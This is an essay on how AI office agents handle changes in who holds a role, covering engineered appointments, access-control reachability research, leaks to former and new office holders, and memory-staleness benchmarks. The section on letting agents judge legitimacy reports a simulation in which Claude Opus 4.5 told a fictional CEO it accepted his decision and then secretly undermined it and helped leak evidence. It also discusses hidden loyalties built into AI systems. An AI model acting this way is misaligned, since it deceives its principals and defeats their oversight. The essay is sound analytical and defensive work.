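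Nearly fourteen months passed between Tan's first direct changes and the backdoor, so a waiting period of a few days or weeks after the appointment would not have helped. Limiting what a maintainer could do alone might have helped, because Tan both built and published the harmful releases. The published package contained a file that activated the backdoor, but the public source code did not include that file. After the discovery, Arch Linux began building the program from the source code instead of that package, which requires less trust in the maintainer.

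After removing an attacker, an organization still has to decide what to do about everything he did in the role. Debian, another Linux project, went back to version 5.4.5, which also dated from Tan's time. Collin's own last release before the attack was 5.4.1. A company that discovers its CFO engineered her own appointment would face a similar decision about every payment she approved, including the ones that look normal.

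### Buying a publisher's role

An attacker can buy a role. QuickLens was a Chrome extension that let people search for whatever was on their screen. TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* reports that it had about 7,000 users and had carried the Chrome store's "featured" badge. Its owner listed it for sale in October 2025, and a new owner took over on 1 February 2026, according to Cyberwarzone's *Chrome extensions turned malicious after ownership transfer*. On 17 February the new owner sent users an update that kept the original functions but also disabled browser protections and tried to steal data from cryptocurrency wallets.

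The security company Annex, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), regards this as a typical weakness of browser extensions, because someone can buy a working extension after the store has reviewed it and send a harmful update to everyone who already has it. A second extension from the same developer, with 800 users, followed a similar path. LayerX, a browser security company, found the pattern in another group of extensions, which behaved normally until shortly after the listed owner changed. LayerX sells protection against such attacks. None of these reports shows what share of all sales end this way.

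The seller had the power to transfer the publisher's role, so the new owner was the real publisher. Whether the appointment counts as engineered depends on what the buyer told the seller, which is not public. Either way, the users were misled, because they had decided to trust the extension under its first owner and their browsers kept installing whatever the current owner published.

Automatic updates are thus role-tracking. An occupant-tracking browser would have asked each user whether to continue when the owner changed, giving QuickLens users a chance to avoid the harmful update. But it would also have delayed security fixes whenever one honest developer sold an extension to another, and many users would probably have clicked "yes" without reading. The same applies to an AI agent that uses software tools written by outsiders. A company that approves a tool should record who publishes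 it and review the approval if the publisher changes, even if the tool looks the same.

### When the attacker controls whoever makes appointments

In the hardest case, the attacker controls the body that fills the role. Suppose he gets three allies onto a company's five-member board by lying about who they are, and they appoint his candidate as CFO. An agent that asks the board for confirmation will get it from a majority of directors, all with genuine titles. The agent would see the same records and get the same answer after an ordinary takeover, in which an investor openly buys most of the shares and elects three directors. It cannot distinguish the two cases without knowing how the directors won their seats.

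Coups have needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal to the leaders personally. They add that the head of an AI project could secretly build loyalties into its systems, and they want developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse and test for hidden loyalties. A role-tracking system would pose a related danger even without a hidden loyalty, since it would obey whoever had captured the office.

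Anthropic's constitution makes a similar argument. It describes Claude as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power requires, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process or by fraud, coercion, deception or getting around legal limits. Claude should also consider whether elections, courts or other checks still limit that power, and whether its holders act openly.

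These questions work best when the wrongdoing is visible. They would probably not have exposed Jia Tan in 2022. Collin made the appointment himself, remained in the project, and discussed the matter on a public mailing list. The likely deception was about who had written some of the emails. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the scale of the power involved, and the absolute ban covers only attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control. Engineering a CFO's appointment at a medium-sized company would fall far below that threshold, so the company could not count on the ban for protection.

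The rule about Anthropic's own requests has a further weakness. Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so someone who captured the company could presumably change the model's instruction to refuse. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the constitution overstates its legitimacy and obscures who has the power to shape the model's behaviour.

### The danger of letting an agent judge legitimacy

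An agent that decides for itself which leaders deserve obedience may also disobey the rightful ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes an Anthropic simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant inside a fictional version of the company. Its instructions included doing "the right thing, even when it's hard". Claude found evidence that a new model might have failed a safety test and brought it to a fictional Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and would go ahead.

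Claude told the chief executive that it respected his right to decide, then secretly worked against his decision and helped an employee take the evidence outside the company. In the scenario, he held the office legitimately, and Claude accepted both this and his authority to make the decision. It overrode him because it thought he was wrong.

Aengus Lynch, who led the research, said this was AI out of control even if the motive was ethical, and asked who would be accountable. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can build such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic may have an incentive to make AI look dangerous. The scenario shows that a model can acknowledge someone's authority and still secretly act against it, but not how often Claude would do this in a real office, particularly since its instructions encouraged it to act on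 its conscience.

Attackers can also exploit an agent's readiness to resist illegitimate leaders by trying to convince it that the real leader is illegitimate. Long's forged minutes did something like this by mentioning a compliance investigation with outside lawyers and claims of unauthorised activity, which made the suspension of Cash look like a proper response to misconduct. An agent trained to watch for captured offices might find such a story more persuasive than an ordinary order.

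Refusing openly is less dangerous than acting secretly. The absolute bans in Anthropic's constitution restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to stop other people, so Claude can always comply by declining. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when it is confident it is right. An office agent with serious doubts about a CFO's appointment could similarly hold a large payment, tell the CFO it is doing so, and notify someone the company chose in advance, such as its outside auditor.

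That person must not owe the position to the CFO or to the directors who appointed her, so the company has to choose them before any doubt arises. Even then, a captured board may be able to replace the auditor or rewrite the agent's instructions by an ordinary vote. The agent could delay such a board and alert someone outside it, but shareholders or a court would have to settle who is CFO.

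## Working out who could come to hold a role

An attacker might try to become CFO through the company's own rules for filling roles. These rules might allow one person to appoint analysts, another to promote them, and a deputy to take over when the CFO is away. If the rules are written down exactly, a computer can often work out whether a given person could ever become CFO, and whom they would have to deceive to do it.

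### Roles and the rules for filling them

Many large organisations use role-based access control, in which administrators give permissions to roles and then assign people to those roles. A payments system might let whoever holds the CFO's role release transfers, rather than giving that permission to Lee personally. One reason to do this, according to *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* (1999), is that the more individual permissions an organisation has to manage, the greater the risk that people keep ones they should have lost.

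Li and Tripunitara's *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* mentions a system at Dresdner Bank with around 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. No single administrator could run it, so a bank of that size has to let many people assign roles, with rules that limit what each of them can do.

*The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) sets out a way to write rules for appointing people to roles and removing them, which later researchers built on. An appointment rule names the administrative role that may act, the condition a candidate must meet, and the roles the candidate may then receive. The condition can require the candidate to hold, or not to hold, certain roles. Other rules list who may remove people from which roles.

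In one example, a project security officer may make a member of the engineering department a production engineer or a quality engineer, but not both. He may promote someone to project lead only if that person already holds both roles, so he can't create a project lead without help from a more powerful administrator. However, another rule lets the department security officer make any member of the department a project lead directly, so an attacker in the department would try to deceive that officer instead.

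Under ARBAC97, a candidate must meet the condition only when he is appointed. If he later loses the role that qualified him, he keeps the one he gained. He also keeps it if the person who appointed him leaves, because Sandhu and colleagues assume that administrators appoint people for the organisation's reasons, not their own. These rules make sense for honest appointments, but they also let an attacker space his deceptions months apart. If HR discovers that he should never have been an analyst and removes only that role, he may still be deputy CFO.

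### Can this person reach this role?

Computer scientists call this question reachability. User u can reach role r if the rules permit a sequence of changes, starting from the present assignments, that ends with u holding r.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied a more general version. They represented a system's permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and a list of rights in each cell. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying rows and columns. The system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

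They proved that no algorithm can decide for every system whether a right can leak. Their commands can imitate any computer program, with rows serving as memory cells and rights as the symbols stored in them. They arranged the imitation so that a right leaks exactly when the program reaches a certain final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every program.

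The proof needs an unlimited supply of new rows. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can always answer the question, though it may take impractically long. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the proof of how hard that case is, which they described in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Harrison and colleagues warned in their 1976 paper against reading too much into the general result, which only means that designers have to study individual systems or restricted classes of them.

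Rules for filling roles can form such a class, because they move people in and out of roles that already exist. Some researchers had claimed that the question remained undecidable for role-based systems. Li and Tripunitara disagreed, and attributed that result to overly complicated administrative rules. They showed that a computer can quickly work out whether Alice could ever become project lead if no rule disqualifies a candidate for holding some role.

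If rules never count a role against a candidate, gaining one role can't prevent someone from gaining another. To find every role Alice could come to hold, a program can start with the roles she has, add every role that some administrator could now give her, and repeat until a round adds nothing. With 1,300 roles, at most 1,300 rounds can add something. Questions that compare whole groups, such as whether everyone with access to the office will always be an employee, are harder. Li and Tripunitara found no fast general method for answering them, and their proof makes one unlikely.

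Conditions that exclude people make even the question about Alice much harder. Accepting one role may bar her from another she needs later, so the order of appointments matters, and someone may have to remove her from a role before she can advance. With 1,300 roles, the number of different combinations a person can hold has 392 digits. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* (Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, 2006) compares the search for a route through these combinations to planning in artificial intelligence, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.

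They proved, partly through this comparison, that reachability under ARBAC-style rules is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case. Jha, Li and colleagues found in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* that several restricted versions are just as hard.

These results describe the worst possible rule sets, and a company's own may be much easier to analyze. *Efficient Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* identifies classes of rule sets, of practical interest, whose difficulty depends mainly on one feature that is often small. If that feature stays fixed, analysis time grows only moderately as the rule set gets larger.

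A company often needs conditions that exclude people from a role to prevent fraud, for example to stop one person being both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager. It can keep these conditions in force but leave them out of a first check. The simplified check may overestimate what an attacker can do but can't underestimate it, so if it finds no route to the role, the real rules don't allow one either. If it does find a route, someone has to see whether the omitted conditions block it.

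### From member of staff to acting CFO

Suppose a company has the four rules below. The post of deputy CFO is vacant, and a different person holds each of the other posts. The payments agent obeys an acting CFO as it would the CFO.

| Who acts | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HR clerk | The candidate is on the staff | The candidate becomes an analyst |
| Finance manager | The candidate is an analyst | The candidate becomes deputy CFO |
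| Office manager | None | The company's records show the CFO as absent |
| Nobody (automatic) | The candidate is deputy CFO, and the records show the CFO as absent | The candidate becomes acting CFO |

An attacker who already works there gets the HR clerk to make him an analyst and the finance manager to make him deputy. He then gets the office manager to record the CFO as absent. The last rule makes him acting CFO, and the agent starts paying what he approves. None of the three people he deceived thought they were choosing someone to run the company's finances.

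He needs all three. Without the HR clerk, he can't become an analyst, so the finance manager can't promote him. Without the finance manager, he remains an analyst. Without the office manager, he becomes a deputy, but his boss is still at work.

The company then adds a rule to help with holidays. When an executive is recorded absent, the HR clerk may name any member of staff as a delegate to act in the executive's place. The attacker now has to deceive only the office manager and the HR clerk. The finance manager has the same powers as before but no longer protects the role.

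Li and Tripunitara recommend running the analysis before every such change. The person responsible for security would check whether the proposed rules still meet the company's requirements and adopt them only if they do. Here the check would have revealed the shorter route before anyone could use it.

### The least number of people to deceive

A company can measure how exposed a role is by the smallest number of people an attacker must deceive to get it. More exactly, for a person u and a role r, it is the size of the smallest group D such that u can reach r when only u and the members of D act. The members of D do whatever u wants within the rules, and u can use any power he gains on the way. In the example, the number was three under the original rules and two with the delegate rule. It is zero if u can take the role without help. If u couldn't reach the role even by deceiving everyone,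 the rules protect it from u completely.

Li and Tripunitara's method provides most of what the calculation needs, because it lets an analyst mark some users as trusted and assume that they will not act. In their example, Alice is a part-time engineer. Carol in human resources can make her full-time, and Bob, a manager, can then make her a project lead. Alice can become project lead if the analyst trusts nobody, but not if he trusts Carol. Trusting only Bob would also block her, so at least two people, Carol and Bob, must act for her to get the role. Harrison and colleagues had similarly suggested leaving "reliable" users out of the table before testing whether a right could leak.

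To find the number, a program can test each person alone, then each pair, then each group of three, until it finds a person or group that is enough. If 50 people can change something, they form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A computer can easily test all of these if each test is fast.

The measure counts each person once, even if the attacker deceives them several times. An outsider would first have to join the staff, but if the same HR clerk registers new employees, the number under the original rules is still three. If the finance manager covers for the office manager in August, the number drops to two for that month.

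The number also depends on the starting situation. When the CFO really is on holiday, nobody has to lie to the office manager, so two people are enough under the original rules and one under the delegate rule. An attacker can wait for a holiday, so the company should calculate the number for a week when the CFO is away.

Rules that hand out administrative powers can further reduce the number of people an attacker must deceive. Suppose the HR clerk may also make any member of staff an assistant to the office manager, with the power to record absences. An attacker who deceives only the clerk can then get that job, record the CFO as absent, and have the clerk name him as the CFO's delegate.

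Such rules also complicate the analysis. Many methods assume that administrative roles are separate from ordinary ones, but the two usually overlap for a finance manager who also promotes her own staff. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, explain that without this assumption the only known method had been to track every user at once. The number of possible situations then grows so fast that no one had been able to build effective tools.

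### What the written rules leave out

The calculation assumes that the rules stay fixed. If one system administrator can rewrite them, an attacker needs to deceive at most one person to reach any role. The company should include the power to change the rules in its analysis, or at least limit that power to very few people.

Administrators can also do things that no appointment rule mentions. An attacker who takes over the HR clerk's account might edit the directory directly, and one who forges board minutes doesn't need an appointment. Informal habits can give people power that the written rules don't show. If everyone treats the CFO's assistant as her deputy whenever she travels, he has her power during those trips, and his replacement will probably inherit it.

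The analysis may also have to cover attributes such as job titles, since a company can base access on them. For example, a payment-approval group might admit anyone with the right title. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021) is part of a body of research on which attributes a user could come to have.

An attack can be hard even when the number is low. Collin could appoint a co-maintainer of XZ Utils by himself, so the number was one, yet about a year passed between Jia Tan's first contribution and the appointment. Three busy people who approve whatever reaches them may give less protection than one careful person. The number is most useful for comparing two versions of the same company's rules, because the people stay the same. For instance, requiring two people to approve delegates would raise the number only if the attacker did not already have to deceive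 the second approver.

Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1999 that a user could be a person or "an autonomous agent". If a company assigns the tasks of the HR clerk, finance manager and office manager to three AI agents built on the same model, the calculation still counts three users. But agents that share a model can share blind spots, as Claudius and Cash did, so a cautious company would count them as one.

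## Leaks to people who have left a role

An outsider usually has to deceive someone to get the CFO's role, but Dana doesn't need to, because she held it honestly until month five. If the agent keeps treating her as CFO, it will send her the cash report every Friday, even though she hasn't asked for it and may not want it.

Such a stale-occupant leak can involve authority as well as information, since Dana may also keep the power to approve payments. The leak starts when the appointment changes, whatever the records show. An agent that tracks the role can therefore leak if nobody has updated the directory, but an agent that tracks the occupant will leak even when the directory is correct.

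### How the agent goes on serving Dana

The simplest cause is an address written into the agent's instruction. The employee who set up the agent in month one may have typed Dana's email address because the software asked for a recipient. Closing her mailbox on her last day would stop the leak, but companies often keep a leaver's mailbox open for a while so they don't lose customers' messages. If Dana was an interim CFO from a consulting firm, her address belongs to that firm and the company can't close it. Closing a mailbox also carries a risk, because an agent built to be persistent might respond to the error message by searching its contacts, finding Dana's private address and trying that. After a failed delivery, the agent should stop and ask who the CFO is.

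The agent's memory can also preserve Dana's position. Suppose the agent noted in month two that "Dana wants the report as a spreadsheet and approves invoices by email". The note doesn't mention her role, so a search of the memory for "CFO" won't find it. When an administrator puts Lee into the directory, the note doesn't change, and on Friday the agent may have Lee's name from the directory and Dana's from its memory.

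An agent can also leak information without sending a message. In month three Dana asked the agent to save a copy of each report in a shared folder, so it gave her access and scheduled a job to do this. From month five it emails the report to Lee, and its log of sent messages shows nothing wrong. But the job still saves each report to the folder, and Dana can still open it. To discover this, someone has to check who can read each place the agent writes to.

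The last cause is the hardest to remove. If Dana connected the agent to the bank by logging in as herself, the bank attributes everything the agent does to her. Disabling her login also stops the agent, so invoices go unpaid and the finance team has a good reason to ask for the login back. If the company leaves the login on, Dana may be able to use it herself, and the bank's records will show her making payments months after she left. Giving the agent its own account avoids this, because the company can then cut off Dana and keep the agent running. Microsoft now offers such accounts in Entra, its directory service.

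When someone leaves, a company normally updates the directory and disables the person's account. Neither step deals with all four causes:

| What still leads to Dana | Effect of correcting the directory | Effect of disabling her company account |
|---|---|---|
| Her address in the instruction | None | Stops the leak, unless the address is private, belongs to another firm or forwards mail elsewhere |
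| A note in the agent's memory | None on the note | May stop delivery, but the agent still treats her as CFO |
| A shared folder | None, unless access depends on the role | Stops the leak, unless she has access through a private account or an open link |
| Her login, used by the agent | None | Stops Dana and the agent together |

Other organisations' agents may have stored Dana's address too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an organisation has "unilateral reach" only over a system in which it governs every agent. The company can search its own agents for Dana's name, but it has to ask its bank and suppliers to search theirs. It has a legal reason to ask because Dana may keep apparent authority with a supplier who hasn't heard that she left.

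### Why a friendly recipient doesn't make it harmless

The emails are a breach even if Dana is trustworthy and deletes them unread, because the company let her see the figures for a job she no longer does, and it has lost most of its control over what happens to them. It can't inspect her new laptop or make her delete old files from it, and an attacker who gets into her private mailbox gets the reports as well. The leak can also hurt Dana. If she joins a competitor, she has to explain why her former employer sends her its cash position every week. If the company's shares trade publicly, any she sells could look like insider dealing.

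She is more likely to tell someone if she is friendly. But she might assume the company wants her to have the report during the handover, and after a few weeks it would be slightly embarrassing to mention it.

A former employee's access can also be harmful even if the person once had every right to the same material. Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, disclosed in April 2022 that a former employee had downloaded reports on customers of its investing service in December 2021. The person had regularly used such reports on the job but downloaded these after leaving. They contained names and brokerage account numbers and, for some customers, the value and contents of their portfolios. Block contacted about 8.2 million current and former customers. It did not explain in its filing why the former employee still had access.

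### Opexus: one account closed and one left open

In the Cash App case information leaked. At Opexus, a company in Washington that supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies, a dismissed employee kept the power to act. Opexus dismissed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter on 18 February 2025. According to Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025), which cites Bloomberg, it told them on a call that the reason was their history of hacking offences. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the following times:

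| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:50 p.m. | The company dismisses both brothers and disables Sohaib's remote connection and Windows account. |
| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb connects and tells his brother that he still has access. |
| 4:56 | Muneeb blocks other users from changing a government database, then deletes it. |
| 4:58 | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database. |
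| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs. |
| 5:52 | By now he has deleted about 96 databases. |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | He copies about 1,805 files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from his company laptop to a USB drive. |

On 15 April 2026, Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury later convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of trafficking in passwords. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb has since tried to withdraw his plea. The case page lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but not which brother it is for.

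Opexus ended Sohaib's access at about the moment he lost his job, but Sims writes that it forgot to close Muneeb's account. That one account was enough for Muneeb to delete a database about every 35 seconds for nearly an hour. An AI agent that refreshed its list of authorised people once a day would have obeyed Muneeb that whole time. A daily refresh might be good enough for the cash report, but it is far too slow for an agent that can delete things or move money.

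Ending Muneeb's network access on time might not have protected the 1,805 files, because he copied them from a laptop he still had, and prosecutors don't say when the files reached it. Ending access also doesn't protect anything a person has already copied. Prosecutors say Muneeb had taken about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network, and that he was still using stolen logins to get into people's email and travel accounts in December 2025.

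Neither case involved an AI agent, and well-documented public cases of an agent that kept running after its owner left the job are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare, because a report sent to one person too many breaks nothing and can go unnoticed, unlike the Akhters' deletions. The closest parallel among the incidents already described is GlobalSign, whose software kept querying an old .mobi directory address until a journalist asked about it.

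### When Dana has only partly left

Many people who leave a role stay with the organisation, so the usual procedures for leavers don't start. If Dana becomes chief executive, the company may well want her to keep seeing the cash report. In that case, it should list the chief executive as a recipient. If it leaves her old access in place because she still works there, she will keep it after her next move too, and by then nobody will remember why she has it.

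When Dana takes six months' leave and Lee stands in for her, the agent has to switch to Lee and then back to Dana. People tend to remember the first change because the work would stop without it. If the agent saved Lee's address, it will keep leaking the report to Lee after Dana returns. The company also has to decide what Dana may do during her leave. She might still be CFO under its rules but have no power to approve payments until she comes back.

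In a secondment, an employer temporarily lends an employee to another organisation. Suppose Dana spends a year running a joint venture that buys from the company. She still needs her company account, so the company can't disable it, but the cash report could now help her negotiate against the company on price. The agent would have to stop treating her as the CFO while still recognising her as an employee.

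A disputed dismissal is harder because the agent may not know whether Dana has left the role. She may argue, perhaps correctly, that the board had no power to remove her. The agent should still hold back her copy of the report until the dispute is settled. The company can send her the reports she missed if she wins, but if she loses, it can't take back figures it sent her while she was suing it. The same reasoning supports holding any payment that only she has approved.

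Some instructions that name a role refer to the person who held it. An instruction to refund the CFO for a flight she booked herself still refers to Dana after she leaves the company. If the company responds to leaks by blocking every message to former employees, it will also block messages about her refund. An agent can usually tell whether an instruction refers to the person or the role by asking whether the recipient needs the message to do the job.

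### Do agents notice that a remembered fact has expired?

The note about Dana would do less harm if agents reliably recognised it as out of date. Two 2026 benchmarks suggest they often don't, for different reasons.

The first problem is that an agent may retrieve an outdated note. Its memory is usually too large for the model to read in full, so software selects the notes that most resemble the question. "Dana is our CFO" and "Lee is our CFO" resemble "Who is our CFO now?" about equally. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the effect with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, including who chaired an organisation, coached a team or headed a government. On the 468 facts reserved for the final test, a standard similarity search put an outdated answer first 53.0% of the time, and a keyword search did so 59.2% of the time.

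Dates help a good deal with this. When the software put the more recent of the two closest notes first, the share of questions with the current answer on top rose from 46.4% to 92.5%. But the old note usually stayed in the material the model then read, and one of the two models Murshed tested gave worse answers with the reordered notes than with the original ones. In another comparison, two systems put the same note first for every question, but only one had removed superseded notes from the rest. Without visible dates, the models' accuracy differed between the two systems by 29.5 points in one case and 65.6 in the other. So an agent that finds Lee's name at the top of its notes may still write to Dana if her name appears below it.

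Overwriting the old note or keeping it away from the model is safer, but the software must then recognise that two notes concern the same thing. When all the notes used full names, exact matching put the current answer first 97.2% of the time. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard, the rate fell to 16.9%. Looser matching achieved 71.4%, and a list of known short forms raised that to 77.6%. Office notes are at least as inconsistent, since colleagues may write "the CFO", "finance" or just "Dana". A company can avoid some of these mismatches by having software file every such note under a fixed identifier for the role.

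Murshed found that Graphiti, a commercial memory system, marks old facts as invalid when new ones arrive, but that its default search doesn't filter out the invalid ones.

A second problem arises when nobody says that anything has changed. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory obsolete without contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that he has broken his leg. They tested each system in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and made an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan, that mentioned neither fact.

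The best model got 55.2% right overall. The systems tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models may do better. Chao and colleagues gave the language models the conversation history directly, and found that systems often retrieved the newer remark but failed to act on it, so most of the trouble was not in finding it.

The Friday job combines the two harder tests. It runs without anyone mentioning Dana or Lee, and its wording ("pay what she approves") makes sense only if a particular woman is still CFO. By month five the agent might have read a message about Dana's farewell lunch and another in which Lee signs off the accounts, but no email that plainly announces a new CFO.

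But the 55.2% figure doesn't predict how often an office agent would leak. The scenarios concern users' private lives, and Chao and colleagues rejected the ones with obvious clues. A clear announcement that Lee has replaced Dana should be much easier to act on, if it reaches the agent and the old notes don't interfere.

### What happens to an agent when its owner leaves

Dana may also be the person responsible for the agent. In Microsoft Entra, agents have a "sponsor" who is accountable for decisions about their access and whether they should keep running. According to Microsoft's overview, if the sponsor leaves, sponsorship automatically passes to the sponsor's manager so that somebody is always accountable.

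A new sponsor may be accountable for an AI agent only on paper. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that unless a company sets up notifications, sponsorship transfers silently. The agent keeps its existing permissions, and the new sponsor doesn't know they are responsible for it.

The transfer may not always happen automatically. Microsoft's setup instructions list it among the optional tasks an administrator can add to the workflow for people who leave or change jobs. Simform, a software company, points out this discrepancy on its blog and adds that the transfer works only if the directory records a manager for the departing person. A company could check its own setup by making a test employee the sponsor of a test agent and then removing the employee.

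Automatic reassignment itself follows a role, because the next sponsor is whoever the directory lists as Dana's manager when she leaves. Anyone who can edit that field can choose who takes over her agents, without touching the agents or pretending to be Dana. The rule also passes sponsorship up to Dana's manager, probably the chief executive, who may inherit agents from several departments and have little idea what they do. Lee, who needs this agent, gets no control over it.

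A company can instead make a group the sponsor, including one whose members are added automatically by job title, which carries the same risk as a payments group built that way. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* warns that after someone's details change, it may take up to 24 hours before that person is recognised as a sponsor through such a group.

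Transferring an agent to a new sponsor doesn't change what the agent does. The Friday instruction still contains Dana's address, and she can still open the shared folder, until the new sponsor checks and corrects both. Expiry dates give the sponsor some reason to do this. A company can give an agent access that lapses on a set date, and Microsoft notifies the sponsor as the date approaches. If the sponsor ignores the notice, the agent loses the access. This may cause problems such as an unpaid invoice, but it also lets someone discover that nobody is looking after the agent.

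Regular reviews could catch the problem earlier. In May, Microsoft staff told customers that companies can require sponsors to check their agents periodically, but that these reviews were still manual (Microsoft, 2026). The site entradiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists policies for inactive agents, periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. The inactivity policy would not catch Dana's agent, which sends a report every Friday.

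## Leaks to the successor

An agent that tracks the role stops sending Dana the cash report in month five, so it no longer leaks to her. But it may start giving Lee things that people meant only for Dana. This can happen without an attack. The board has appointed Lee and the directory is correct, but the agent hands over everything it holds for "the CFO", including what a colleague told Dana about his health.

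### Office, confided and private content

By month five the agent has months of messages, notes and files from Dana's time. Some of this is office content, which would have gone to anyone in the post. Some is confided content, which people told Dana because she was CFO but expected her to keep to herself. The rest is private content, which reached the office only because Dana used the office's mailbox or agent.

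| Content | Example | Who should have it from month five |
|---|---|---|
| Office | An invoice awaiting approval, or a tax authority's letter to "the CFO" | Lee |
| Confided | An analyst tells Dana that he has depression and needs shorter days for a while | Depends on the terms on which he told her |
| Private | An email from Dana's sister | Dana, or nobody |

Confided content is the hardest to place. Dana knows about the analyst's illness because of her job, and Lee now has that job.

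### Why the role alone doesn't determine who should know

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum (2004) proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, helps with cases like the analyst's. Under this theory, information about people may flow freely as long as it follows the norms of the setting in which they shared it, so privacy doesn't require secrecy. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes such a norm by five things: the information's sender, recipient, subject and type, and the condition on which it passes. She calls this condition a transmission principle. It might be that the subject consents, that the law requires disclosure, or that the recipient keeps the matter in confidence.

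The analyst sent his medical information to his head of department, in confidence, so that she could arrange his hours. Lee has since replaced her. Nissenbaum describes recipients by the capacity in which they act, so on a quick reading her theory seems to support giving Lee everything.

Taking over a role doesn't automatically entitle someone to what people told their predecessor, because the transmission principle depends on the terms on which people shared the information. One of Nissenbaum's examples of a violation is a priest who tells a third party what he heard in confession. A new priest who takes over the parish holds the same office, but parishioners don't expect the old one to brief him on their confessions. A patient, however, may well expect the new doctor at a practice to read her file, because otherwise she would have to explain everything again.

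People rarely state those terms. To judge whether a flow of information is legitimate, Nissenbaum weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Similarly, staff who expect every confidence to pass to the next CFO will tell the current one less. But Lee needs to know that the analyst has permission to leave early, or Lee may discipline him. The agent can tell Lee about the arrangement without revealing the diagnosis.

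The theory covers only information about people, so it barely applies to the cash report. Nissenbaum also acknowledges a gap in the theory, because a company that isn't allowed to receive certain data from another company can sometimes get it by buying that company. She is therefore inclined to add a sixth element, how the information is used. A change of CFO resembles such a takeover because Lee gets the analyst's message by taking over the mailbox or memory that contains it. Nobody sends the message to Lee, so a safeguard that checks only outgoing messages would miss the leak.

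### Phone numbers and domains that change hands

When an identifier outlasts its holder, the next holder can receive the previous one's information. About 35 million US phone numbers go out of use each year, and carriers may reassign a number after 45 days. *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers* (Lee and Narayanan, 2021) examined 259 numbers that T-Mobile and Verizon were offering to new customers. The researchers entered the numbers on the account-recovery pages of six large websites, including Amazon, Google and PayPal. For 171 of the numbers, or 66%, at least one site showed that it had an account for that number.

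That share doesn't apply to all available numbers, because the researchers, as an attacker would, chose blocks that looked recycled. They also didn't try to enter any account. But 100 of the numbers had an account on at least one of four sites where a user could rely on text messages both to reset the password and to pass the second login check. Whoever got such a number could take over an account set up that way.

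The new holder of a phone number can receive someone else's information without trying to. The researchers obtained 200 recycled numbers and monitored them for a week, and nearly 10% received sensitive calls or texts meant for a previous owner. They also mention a journalist who changed her number and soon got texts with blood test results.

Someone who buys a failed company's domain can get into its former employees' accounts. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google’s OAuth Flaw*, Ayrey, of the security company Truffle Security, describes how he bought one failed startup's domain and recreated its employees' email addresses. He couldn't read their old email, but with Google's login button he got into their accounts on services such as ChatGPT, Slack and Zoom, and into HR systems that held social security numbers. Services that identify users only by email address and company domain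 cannot distinguish the domain's new owner from the old one.

Google also supplies a supposedly permanent identifier for each user, which could in theory prevent this. But Ayrey considers it unreliable, because an engineer at a large technology company told him that the identifier changed in about 0.04% of logins, which affected hundreds of the company's users in a week. Google at first declined to act on his report, then reopened it in December 2024, but had still not fixed the problem when he published the finding in 2025. Ayrey roughly estimates that more than 10 million accounts are at risk, based on over 100,000 domains he found for sale and the assumption that each startup had ten employees and used ten services.

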